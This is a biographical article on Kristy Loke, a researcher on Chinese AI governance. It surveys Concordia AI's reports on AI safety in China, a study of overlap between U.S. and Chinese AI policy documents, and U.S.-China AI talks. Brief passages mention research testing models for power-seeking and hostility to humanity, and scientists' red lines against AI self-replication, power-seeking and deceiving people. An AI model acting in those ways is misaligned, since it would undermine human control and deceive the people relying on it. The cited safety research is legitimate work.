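# Kristy Loke: career as a researcher on Chinese AI policy

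## Education, work in finance and research posts

Kristy Loke is a researcher who studies how China develops and governs artificial intelligence (AI). Loke worked in corporate finance and risk in Hong Kong before turning to research full time. Since then, Loke has held fellowships or affiliations at four organisations that work on AI safety and governance. Loke's published work mostly explains Chinese policy to readers outside China.

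AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that guide how people build and use AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, though Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise with which Loke has worked, also includes narrower systems with dangerous capabilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match or outperform humans at most cognitive tasks, though people define it differently. In *CHINA'S AI REVOLUTION*, an interview on the podcast Preparing for AI from about November 2024, Loke said that some Chinese legal experts define AGI by the breadth of a system's cognitive abilities, while some technology leaders define it by its effect on jobs and productivity. Loke also said that the heads of the Chinese start-ups Moonshot and Zhipu expect to recognize AGI when they reach it.

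### What a researcher on Chinese AI policy does

Loke and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh noted in The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, that as of 2025 China had no broad law on AI, although the State Council, the country's cabinet, had been working towards one since mid-2023. The state's requirements for AI developers are therefore spread across many documents, most of them in Chinese.

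*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which Loke co-wrote with seven others, draws on most of the kinds of document that a specialist in Chinese AI policy has to read. Some are regulations, such as the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what a user sees next. Others are more technical standards, such as TC260-003, which sets out information about a model that its provider has to disclose. Communist Party resolutions state intentions in much more general terms. In one adopted in 2024, the Central Committee promised oversight systems for AI safety. Company white papers have no official standing, but they show how firms apply the rules in practice.

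Much of the skill in studying Chinese AI policy is judging how much weight to give a document. In 2023 a group of Chinese scholars drafted a model AI law, and Concordia AI led its translation into English. DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, then asked specialists to comment on the draft. In Webster and Zhou's *Forum*, which collects the replies, Graham Webster of DigiChina treated the draft as an early sign of how some influential policy thinkers were approaching the law. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI pointed out that it was an early text from outside government, and advised readers to concentrate on its structure and the main risks it covered. The draft was not settled policy, but it was one of the few public clues to what the law might contain.

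Loke also compares versions of the same text, which can reveal concessions that the final version alone would not. In an interview on Preparing for AI, Loke said that the generative AI rules the government released for comment in April 2023 required complete accuracy in what models produce, and that the version that took effect that August dropped the requirement because the industry could not have worked with it. Loke follows what company leaders tell the Chinese press as well, and in the same interview drew on Chinese-language interviews with Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng.

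### Degrees and finance

According to DigiChina's profile, Loke took a first degree at the University of Warwick, in philosophy, politics and economics, and has a master's degree (MA) from the University of Hong Kong, in international and public affairs. The public biographies list no degree in computer science. Loke says the MA included a semester at George Washington University in Washington, D.C. These sources give no dates for the degrees or the semester.

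Before becoming a full-time researcher, Loke worked in corporate risk and corporate finance in Hong Kong. DigiChina describes the focus as emerging Chinese technology companies, and Loke describes the role as a finance and risk analyst with a focus on the Chinese technology sector. Neither description includes an employer or a year, and it is unclear whether the MA came before, during or after the finance work.

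Loke's finance work already concerned Chinese technology companies, so the move into policy research changed the questions Loke studied more than the country or the industry. On Preparing for AI, Loke said that living mostly in Hong Kong, then for some years in the United Kingdom and most recently in the United States, had informed the choice of research topics. This partly explains Loke's interest in relations between the United States and China, but not why Loke left finance.

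In the second part of the interview, which Cartwright and Rhodes released in January 2025 in *CHINA'S AI REVOLUTION*, Loke spoke of following developments in Chinese AI safety closely from 2021 onwards. In the first part, Loke described watching Chinese AI more intensely since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. That release came a little over a month after the United States imposed its first export controls on advanced chips bound for China, and Loke treated the two events together as the start of a new period for Chinese AI. By this account, Loke's interest predates ChatGPT by a year or more and may have begun while Loke was still working in finance.

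### GovAI, The Future Society and Concordia AI

Loke's earliest research post with a known date is a 2023 winter fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford. GovAI runs summer and winter fellowships for people early in their careers, who spend three months on a supervised research project in AI governance while learning about the field and meeting people who work in it. This makes the fellowship a plausible first step for someone coming from another profession. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2023 Wrap Up*, some of that winter's fellows extended earlier work, while others took up new subjects. GovAI advertised its summer fellowship of the same year as full-time, independent research with the team in Oxford, and offered a stipend for accommodation, travel and living costs. The winter terms were probably similar.

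Loke has described the GovAI research in general terms, as being about how ChatGPT affected the Chinese government's thinking on innovation and AGI, and what Chinese companies were doing in response. Its dates are unclear. In about November 2024, Loke called the time at GovAI the most recent work, although a 2023 winter fellowship would by then have been well over a year in the past. Loke may have been speaking loosely, or may have kept working with GovAI after the fellowship. Some connection lasted, because two GovAI researchers, Stephen Clare and Aris Richardson, were among Loke's co-authors on the study by Siddiqui and colleagues, whose team collected and analysed its documents between April and June 2024.

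Loke was also an affiliate of Concordia AI and of The Future Society, a non-profit that researches AI governance policy and that Loke describes as based in Paris. The biographies put both affiliations in the past but do not give dates or describe the duties. Organisations call both part-time contract researchers and people who occasionally attend events "affiliates", so the title alone does not show how involved Loke was. The credits in Concordia AI's reports on AI safety in China give some idea of what Loke contributed there.

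### Independent research

Loke is then listed for some time as an independent researcher. The study that Siddiqui and colleagues presented at an academic conference in Athens in June 2025 gives Loke's affiliation as "Independent" and country as the United States, but this does not show who funded the work.

When Cartwright and Rhodes recorded their interview, Loke was writing a piece on Chinese proposals for an AI law with Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and hoped to publish it soon. The hosts introduced Loke as working on ways for the United States and China to cooperate on AI risks, the Chinese state's ambitions in frontier AI, and China's attempt to build an economic model around innovation in science and technology. The notice for a talk in Toronto, *How does China actually view AGI development*, covers similar topics and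 adds Chinese political economy. Loke's work thus includes industrial policy and the behaviour of companies as well as regulation, and experience of corporate finance would be of some use for the first two.

Loke lists MIT Technology Review, the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, The Wire China and DigiChina as outlets that have featured these analyses. "Featured" can mean that Loke wrote an article or that a reporter quoted Loke, a considerable difference when judging Loke's output. The answer is clear only for The Wire China, where Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2025 article. Quotation is perhaps more likely for MIT Technology Review and IEEE Spectrum, but this is a guess based on how often their journalists interview specialists.

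DigiChina publishes analyses, translations and forums, in which invited specialists each write a short signed comment on a new document or event. A recent example is its forum on the World AI Conference of July 2026, at which Xi Jinping gave the keynote address. Loke's profile on the site suggests at least one signed contribution, but it is unconfirmed whether that was to this forum, the 2023 forum on the draft law or something else.

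Loke has also written that the research directly informed leading AI safety institutes, AI companies and partners in the United Nations, which would be a notable reach for someone working largely outside institutions. Loke does not name these bodies or say what they did with the research, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

### The MATS fellowship and the present role

Loke's most recent known post is a research fellowship at MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars), a non-profit programme with offices in Berkeley and London that pairs fellows with experienced mentors for research on AI safety. It has supported more than 400 researchers. Most of its work has been technical, with less on governance, and much has concerned alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. MATS's *Guang-Yuan Hao*, a profile of one former fellow, describes a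 ten-week research phase in summer 2024 with about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, of whom at least four worked on governance. If later cohorts had a similar balance, a specialist in Chinese policy would have been in a minority there.

Hao's profile also lists the cohort, two mentors at the Center for AI Safety and the research topics. Loke's biographies give only the title of research fellow and a general field, China's AI governance and innovation strategies. Loke's mentor, project and cohort are not known.

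Profiles of Loke give different current titles. DigiChina has "independent researcher", while The Wire China's author page has "MATS research fellow", the title Loke also uses. All three descriptions are undated, but other evidence shows that "independent researcher" is the older title. It appears in the note at the end of Loke's Wire China article, *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, which discusses policy announcements from July 2025, so Loke was still using it in the second half of that year. The author page must have changed afterwards. The notices for Loke's talks fit this order, with the older title used for the Toronto talk on AGI and the MATS title for a talk on open-weight models.

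*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) provides the firmest date for Loke's MATS fellowship. The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis published the report after the World AI Conference in July and before a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping expected on September 24. The editors introduce Loke, one of four contributors, as a MATS research fellow who studies China's AI governance. Loke therefore joined MATS between the second half of 2025 and the summer of 2026. MATS fellowships are temporary, so this description of Loke may already be out of date.

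## Concordia AI and the State of AI Safety in China reports

Concordia AI (安远AI) advises on AI safety and governance in China, supports technical safety research there and promotes international cooperation on AI risks. Since October 2023 it has published *State of AI Safety in China*, a series of English-language reports for readers outside the country. It is unconfirmed whether Loke contributed to the series while at Concordia AI.

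### Loke's role as an affiliate

Loke's DigiChina profile mentions no report. The best evidence of what affiliates did is the series' second report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), whose only authors are Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse. In the acknowledgements, they thank Concordia AI's affiliates and collaborators for several rounds of review and for helping to curate a database of papers on frontier AI safety. They call the help with the database "an essential foundation for our research", but do not name anyone who gave it.

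Loke may have been one of these people, and if so probably checked draft sections or helped find papers and decide which ones qualified. Checking drafts seems a better fit for a specialist in Chinese policy than sorting machine-learning papers, though this is a guess. Either task would have been a real contribution but would not make Loke an author.

Loke may have been affiliated with Concordia AI without working on the reports, since the organization also publishes a newsletter, translates the views of Chinese experts and hosts forums. If Loke did contribute, it was more likely to the first two editions than to the later ones, because Loke was publishing as an independent researcher by June 2025 and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists Loke as a contributor under MATS. Without dates for the affiliation, this is only an inference.

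### Tse, Ng and Zhou

Brian Tse founded Concordia AI and is its chief executive. The host of a 2024 Carnegie Council podcast episode, also titled *The State of AI Safety in China*, introduced him as a policy affiliate of GovAI and part of the consultative network for the United Nations' advisory body on AI as well. Tse shared the 2023 report with other attendees at the UK AI Safety Summit and later co-wrote the 2024 report. He and Loke both studied at the University of Hong Kong and had ties to GovAI, but it is unclear whether either connection led to Loke's affiliation.

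Kwan Yee Ng was Concordia AI's senior programme manager when the 2024 report came out, and has degrees from the London School of Economics and Peking University. Ng explained on the podcast that a report on China seemed necessary because, after the release of ChatGPT, some influential people had described AI as a zero-sum contest and argued that China was unlikely to act on the risks. Ng wanted to find out how much China cared about those risks and whether it would act on them. Ng later presented the 2024 findings to other researchers. In an October 2024 talk, *AI Policy in China*, Ng (2024) arranged Chinese policy in layers, from binding regulations to softer measures. Ng also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), having worked on an earlier version under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

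Less is on record about Jason Zhou, who is listed first among the 2024 authors. Zhou also wrote Concordia AI's comment for DigiChina's forum on the draft AI law.

All three belong to the field they describe. Tse and Ng also co-wrote a long survey of alignment research with several of China's most senior AI scientists, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a late-2023 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. Such contacts probably help them find out what Chinese researchers are doing, but they also make the reports an insider's view.

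### The October 2023 report

Concordia AI released the first report on October 23, 2023, nine days before the UK summit opened. It is about 160 pages long and covers domestic governance, China's positions abroad, technical research, expert opinion, company practice and public opinion. Concordia AI knew of no earlier attempt to survey the whole field.

Its main finding on regulation was that China had built strong tools for governing AI but was not yet using them against frontier risks. Chinese rules had already created a registry of algorithms and required reviews of certain AI services. The state could adapt both to cover the most capable models. An expert draft of the national AI law partly did so by building on the registry to require licences for riskier uses.

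That same month, the government finalised the rules for another such tool, ethics review. Concordia AI explained in the newsletter that institutions doing research in ethically sensitive fields would need a review committee of at least seven members. The authorities would also have to arrange an outside expert review before development began on some projects, including highly autonomous decision-making systems that could endanger health or safety. Most Chinese AI rules apply later, once a product is close to release. Concordia AI thought the value of ethics review for AI safety would depend on how strictly officials enforced the rules.

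Concordia AI found that technical research was more advanced than a year earlier and that at least 13 notable laboratories were publishing on safety. Most of them worked on variants of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its further training. Chinese work on robustness, the ability of a system to withstand unusual or hostile inputs, was already well known abroad. Tests for dangerous capabilities were missing. Companies had published general ethics principles since 2018, but the safety tests they disclosed mainly covered truthfulness and toxic content.

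The findings on opinion were weaker. A few leading Chinese experts had worried about advanced AI as early as 2016, and by 2023 the subject was often discussed at the country's main AI conferences. For the wider public, Concordia AI had only old surveys with few participants and imprecise questions. One survey suggested that both the public and AI scholars saw AGI as a possible threat to human existence but still wanted to develop it.

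Concordia AI briefed more than a dozen organisations on the report, including the Brookings Institution and Google DeepMind. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding recommended it in the newsletter ChinAI. In a later article about the findings in Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine in Shanghai, he agreed that China had made substantial progress and credited university researchers as well as policymakers.

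### One Chinese term for safety and security

The Chinese term for the subject of these reports, 人工智能安全, is broader than "AI safety". The first four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and the last two, *anquan*, can mean either "safety" or "security". Zhou, Ng and Tse define AI safety as protection against broadly harmful consequences of AI, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as preventing others from attacking or compromising an AI system. A Chinese official who calls for more 人工智能安全 might mean either or both.

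They handled this by limiting the 2024 report to safety. It leaves out data security, the physical security of AI facilities, autonomous weapons and the protection of model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). It keeps subjects that belong to both fields, such as the robustness of models to attack and the use of AI for cyberattacks or for making biological and chemical weapons. Where a Chinese text is ambiguous, the report uses "AI safety/security". Ding uses the same compromise in the title of a translated report in *ChinAI #343*. The 2024 report's translations still seem inconsistent in places. It refers to a "Safety and Security Governance Committee" at an industry alliance, and elsewhere to an "AI Safety Governance Committee" that appears to be the same body.

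Much Chinese work labeled *anquan* concerns what a model may say. In October 2023 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published draft requirements for generative AI. Concordia AI counted 31 items in the draft, including content that violates "socialist core values" and discriminatory content. Developers would ask a model 1,000 test questions and check its answers by hand, and at least 90% would have to pass. The draft was not aimed at risks such as help with weapons, though regulators could use the same method to test for them.

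In *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), critics at the China Media Project think the difference goes well beyond translation. They support dialogue on catastrophic risks, but argue that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". This warning is fair for official documents but applies less to the research papers that Concordia AI counts, because Zhou, Ng and Tse chose those by subject, without relying on the word in the title. Counting official uses of 人工智能安全 would greatly overstate concern about frontier AI.

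### What the 2024 update counted

The update, published on May 14, 2024, is a 107-slide deck. For the technical section, Concordia AI gathered papers and preprints from April 2023 to May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. It included only work on frontier models, mainly large models and AI for scientific research, and sorted the papers by subject, such as alignment, robustness or the evaluation of dangerous abilities.

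By this count, Chinese researchers released nearly 15 frontier safety papers a month over the last six months, up from an average of 6 a month over the previous seven. Alignment was the most common subject. Some of the work addressed risks that researchers had largely not studied a year earlier. Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a benchmark with questions on biological and chemical harms, and a group at Tianjin University had begun to test models for signs of power-seeking.

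The number of papers grew substantially, but this does not show whether safety took up a bigger share of Chinese AI research, because work on large models of every kind was expanding quickly. Zhou, Ng and Tse also found little research on interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. They say this is partly because many such studies use smaller models, which the database excludes under its rule about frontier models.

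A research group counted as a main group if at least one of its members was among the last two or three names, where senior researchers usually appear, on three or more papers in the database. Eleven groups qualified, down from 13 in the 2023 report. Five groups dropped out, two at Tsinghua University became one entry, and four joined. The threshold was much higher than in 2023, so the drop does not indicate declining interest.

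Eight of the 11 groups had a senior safety researcher who had won or been nominated for a best-paper award at a leading conference, or who ranked among the top 2% of scientists in the field by citations. The authors took this as a sign that future safety work would be good, but acknowledged that the measures are incomplete and lag behind events. The awards and citations show that able people have entered the field, but the inference is rather generous because those people may have earned them for work unrelated to safety.

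The update is less encouraging about companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhipu and DeepSeek had each described efforts to make models follow instructions or avoid toxic content, but no tests for more extreme risks. Concordia AI could not verify Ant Group's claim that nearly 20% of the technical staff on its large models worked on ethics. One industry alliance had published a safety benchmark that mostly covered content and data security, but a small part covered whether a model demanded rights or showed hostility to humanity.

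At a meeting in Beijing, Chinese and foreign scientists had gone further, agreeing on five "red lines" that AI should not cross: replicating or improving itself autonomously, seeking power, assisting weapons development, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving people. Those who signed statements from this series of meetings included Zhang Peng, the Zhipu chief executive whose interviews Loke follows. The group, which Concordia AI described as small but influential, did not speak for the government. Of the eight unofficial or semi-official dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two had focused on frontier AI.

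### Fees and independence

Concordia AI says that it is independent and that no government or political group funds it. In the 2024 report, it disclosed consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, and said these dealings were unrelated to the report. It did not give the sums or name the companies, so readers cannot tell whether the report assesses any of them.

Concordia AI's other ties may matter as much as the fees. It was deputy chief expert on the safety committee of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which four central government departments oversee. The 2024 report rates that committee as the alliance's most active on frontier safety. Concordia AI lists the post openly, but its role is probably a reason to discount the rating a little. More recently, it has worked directly with a developer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier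 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with staff of Z.AI, formerly Zhipu.

Zhou, Ng and Tse argue that this involvement lets them understand the field. Their argument has some merit, and the findings on Zhipu and DeepSeek in 2024 suggest that the organisation was not protecting potential clients. The paper database is also public, so outsiders can check the counts more easily than the judgements about companies and committees.

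### The 2025 and 2026 editions

*AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's shorter review of 2024, mostly followed the same structure but left out public opinion, the area with the poorest data. Concordia AI then published full reports in 2025 and 2026. It announced the 2026 edition on July 14, together with an interactive website. Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad signed the announcement, but they may not have written the report.

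Concordia AI's count of papers has continued to rise, from around 36 in June 2025 to 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The April figure is more than nine times the monthly average that the 2024 report gives for most of 2023. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, an account of a visit to Chinese AI researchers, reports more than tenfold growth because it starts from "a couple of papers a month" in 2023. Both comparisons show a large increase, but they are only approximate.

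Concordia AI now also tests models itself. In July 2026 it launched the second version of a platform that monitors frontier AI risks, and in August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. In September 2026 it reported that China's AI regulator had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of combining it with biology. The 2023 finding that the state was not using its tools to address frontier risks may therefore no longer hold.

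## A study of common ground in U.S. and Chinese AI documents

Loke's part in Concordia AI's reports is uncertain, but Loke is a named author of *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. Siddiqui and colleagues presented this study in June 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing. They compared U.S. and Chinese documents on AI to find subjects the two countries could usefully discuss. They cite U.S.-Soviet cooperation to prevent accidental nuclear detonations during the Cold War as a precedent. They believe such cooperation usually begins with a long dialogue in which rivals work out their shared interests.

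### Loke and the other authors

Loke is third of the eight authors, after Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, in the United Kingdom, and Lujain Ibrahim of the University of Oxford, whom a note marks as core contributors. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the ChinAI newsletter, is last. The other four are the two GovAI researchers, Marianne Lu of Stanford University, and Conor McGlynn of Harvard University. The paper has no statement of who did what. Loke's place directly after the core contributors may reflect a larger share of the work, but this is weak evidence because teams order names in different ways.

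Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents in their original language. About two-thirds of the documents were Chinese, so Loke probably worked on some of those, though this is a guess. The Cold War argument draws on Ding's research into how rivals share nuclear safety technology, and the team used his translations of a Tencent safety report and of the results of a Chinese safety benchmark. Ding is at George Washington University, where Loke spent a semester, but it is unclear whether they met there.

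### How the team compared the documents

In April 2024 the team collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States. They found the government documents in Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, and in Concordia AI's 2023 report, and added white papers and technical papers from AI companies. They concentrated on documents from 2023 or later, going back to 2021 where recent material was scarce. They left out local rules, court decisions and international declarations because they wanted to know how each country described its priorities to a domestic audience. They used only official texts as government sources, except for two scholars' drafts of a Chinese AI law.

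The team then went through each document line by line and labelled the relevant passages. They took most of the labels from AGORA (the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive), a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology for classifying AI policy documents. AGORA's labels apply to whole documents, so the team adapted them to single passages. They also added two categories, one for dangerous capabilities and one for using AI to improve safety, which brought the totals to eight kinds of risk and 13 approaches to governance. They labelled 430 passages, 241 from Chinese documents and 189 from U.S. documents.

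For each category, two authors separately judged how far the countries agreed and settled any differences by discussion. They rated the overlap strong if most or all of the material showed the same understanding, moderate if it showed some shared understanding but also important differences, and weak if most of it showed different understandings or emphases.

### Where the documents agree

Siddiqui and colleagues reached these grades:

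| Overlap | Risks | Approaches to governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Lack of transparency to users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; convening stakeholders |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias and discrimination; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | New rules and institutions; watermarking and other technical measures; evaluations; adversarial testing; external audits; licensing and registration |
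| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilots and test sites |

The U.S. and Chinese documents overlapped more on risks than on approaches to governance. Overlap was weak for one of the eight risks and five of the 13 approaches. This may explain why overlap was strong on transparency to users but weak on disclosure. The transparency category covers the risk that people cannot find out how an AI system works or what it based a decision on, while disclosure is an approach to governance in which rules or incentives lead developers and others to release information. The team discussed in detail only the categories with strong or moderate overlap, so readers cannot see why privacy, liability and disclosure were graded weak.

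The strong grades in governance seem generous. On using AI to improve safety, the U.S. evidence includes President Biden's instruction to pilot AI tools that find and fix software flaws, and Tencent's suggestion that AI could spot unusual web traffic is a close match. But the team also counted Zhipu's argument that wide access to language models is itself a defence against harm, which is a rather different idea. On convening stakeholders, much of the Chinese evidence comes from scholars' draft laws and from the mix of organisations behind technical standards. Agreement on this point is not very informative, because few governments would object to consulting experts and companies.

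Some of the moderate grades cover large practical differences. For example, both countries had a form of registration. Under Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, developers had to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. In China, providers have to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration if their services could mobilise the public. The U.S. rule used computing power as a rough sign of capability, while the Chinese rule depends on social influence.

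U.S. and Chinese documents both discuss external audits. U.S. companies had promised the White House that outsiders would test their models, partly because independent testers are more likely to find problems after release. An Alibaba white paper presented a neutral third party as an option for companies that could not do the evaluation themselves.

### Two ways of testing for chemical weapons risk

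Officials in both countries worry that AI could help someone make a chemical weapon, but they assess the risk differently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-linked research institute, included hazardous chemicals among more than 20 items in a safety benchmark. It listed them under content security as a violation of laws and regulations, alongside gambling and pornography. In this approach, the problem is the text that a model produces. Biden's order directed officials to consider how much AI would add to an attacker's ability, compared with what the internet already offers, and to weigh this against the help that AI gives defenders.

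A model could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. A model that repeated textbook facts about a dangerous chemical might fail a content test even though it told an attacker almost nothing new. A model that helped someone through a series of ordinary-looking laboratory problems might pass the content test and still be dangerous. Officials who exchanged results without noticing the difference between the tests could easily think they had measured the same thing.

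The Chinese approach was changing while the team worked. CAICT later renamed the category to refer to "bottom lines" and "red lines". In 2024 TC260 referred in a safety standard to the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, then removed the reference in a later draft. Siddiqui and colleagues thought the overlap on weapons was quite strong, but they rated the overlap on dangerous capabilities as a whole only moderate. They found much less Chinese discussion of persuasion, self-replication and the evasion of human control.

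### Four recommendations

The team made four recommendations, each for different people to carry out:

- The two governments should strengthen their official dialogue and use it for national security questions, such as how to test models for dangerous capabilities. A subgroup could discuss how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, since both countries want to prevent the theft of model weights.
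- Standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization, or new forums, should hold technical discussions on reliability, robustness and adversarial testing. These should concern the safety of commercial products and leave national security out.
- Industry groups should work with Chinese companies on tracing and labelling AI-generated content. The team's example is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which could bring Chinese companies into its existing discussions or set up a separate track for them.
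- Organisers of Track II dialogues, which are unofficial talks between experts from different countries, should take up newer ideas. Yale Law School and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences could add computing thresholds and model registration to their existing dialogue. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, the series in which scientists agreed on red lines in Beijing, could discuss how AI might improve safety.

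Separating product standards from weapons risks seems sensible, because a dispute over one need not stop work on the other. But the recommendations only loosely follow the grades for overlap. The government dialogue would concentrate on dangerous capabilities and evaluations, where overlap is moderate, and the team proposed nothing specific on transparency to users, where overlap is strong. The team seems to have considered how important each subject is as well as how much the documents agree on it.

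They also relied on Track II talks as evidence that the two governments could agree on which dangers to test for and where to set red lines. The talks are weaker evidence than the documents because officials, unlike scientists at an unofficial meeting, have to consider how a limit would hurt their own companies and armed forces.

### Weaknesses and the authors' reply

Another team might have graded the same documents differently. Siddiqui and colleagues did not formally measure how often coders working separately would give a passage the same label. They relied on their expertise, group review of uncertain passages and an editor's checks of samples. These steps probably caught mistakes, but outsiders cannot tell how much the grades depend on who gave them. The line between strong and moderate looks especially open to judgement.

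The two sets of passages also come from different kinds of source. About 85% of the U.S. passages (161 of 189) came from executive-branch documents. In the Chinese set, nearly half came from companies and only about a third from state and Party bodies. Some of the overlap is therefore between the White House and companies such as Alibaba or Tencent. The team had a fair reason for including companies, partly that they take part in setting standards, but a company's agreement does not establish that the Chinese government agrees.

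The central U.S. document was Biden's executive order, which Donald Trump rescinded in January 2025, the same month the team submitted the paper. This affects the findings on transparency and reliability less, because the U.S. evidence for them is a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that predates the order. Most of the U.S. evidence on convening stakeholders and on registration comes from the order itself, so those grades describe a policy that had ended by the time the paper came out.

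The team acknowledged this and replied that much of U.S. policy continues from one president to the next. Under both Trump and Biden, the government sought influence over global standards, restricted China's access to advanced chips and was willing, within limits, to negotiate with Beijing. The reply is only partly convincing. Chip controls and competition over standards are signs of rivalry, so their continuation doesn't show that the U.S. and Chinese governments still see the same risks. The team also noted that Trump's officials avoided the word "safety". The willingness to negotiate matters more for a study about dialogue, and later events have mostly supported the team on that point.

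The team also warned that common ground is not necessarily where dialogue would be most valuable. Governments may gain little from discussing what they already agree on, and much more from clearing up a misunderstanding that could lead to a crisis. Some benefits of talking do not depend on agreement. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported former U.S. officials' view that talks on AI safety would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

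### Official talks in 2025 and 2026

The team did its analysis shortly after the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions about nuclear weapons. In South Korea in autumn 2025, Xi told Trump that prospects for cooperation on AI were good, but the U.S. side did not acknowledge discussing the subject, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. At that point, the two governments had held no rounds of their official AI dialogue since Geneva.

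Government talks on AI resumed in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety, as Chow reported. The first took place in the United States in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Earlier AI talks between the two governments had taken place outside the trade mechanism. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November. *Urgent* (2026), an announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that they would also set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

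The two governments used different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence". The difference may be only branding, but it leaves some doubt about whether both sides mean the same systems.

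The plans for November resembled the study's recommendation for governments. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The team had not proposed an alert channel, and there is no evidence that the study influenced either government.

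*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state broadcaster-linked account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), argued that the two countries must settle what counts as a major risk, and which model behaviour amounts to a serious loss of control, before they can agree on more complex rules. The difference over hazardous chemicals is a good example of why. The commentary also called for rules on which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and the consequences of failing to do so.

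It is unconfirmed whether the November round took place. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Xinhua's account of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a session on AI. Five days after the meeting, Caixin published an opinion article by Gilad Abiri, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), with a caption that still described the next dialogue as set for November. Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

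Michelle Ng (2026) of The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that there was new tension over U.S. restrictions on advanced AI chips despite the warmth between Trump and Xi. The two leaders expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

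## The argument that China is not racing to AGI

In an article published by The Wire China on September 14, 2025, Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that China is not racing to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, studies the risks and governance of frontier AI at the university's Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh were responding to American technologists and policymakers who have claimed since the release of ChatGPT that the United States and China are racing to AGI, and that the winner will gain a crucial strategic advantage. The Biden administration reportedly designed its chip export controls partly to secure a lead in AGI, and prominent think tanks have since called for an AGI "Manhattan project".

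### The 2025 article

According to Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh's Wire China article, most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent. They see current methods as a promising step toward it, but probably not enough. The top leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and it was unclear whether they wanted it.

Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh think China's leaders mainly want AI to help the economy move away from growth based on low-cost exports, a shift that depends on many firms using AI. The two researchers judge that Chinese models such as Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3 matched the Western frontier during 2024. That would have been a natural moment to start a state-led push for AGI, but the government put more effort into adoption through its AI+ Initiative. Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project.

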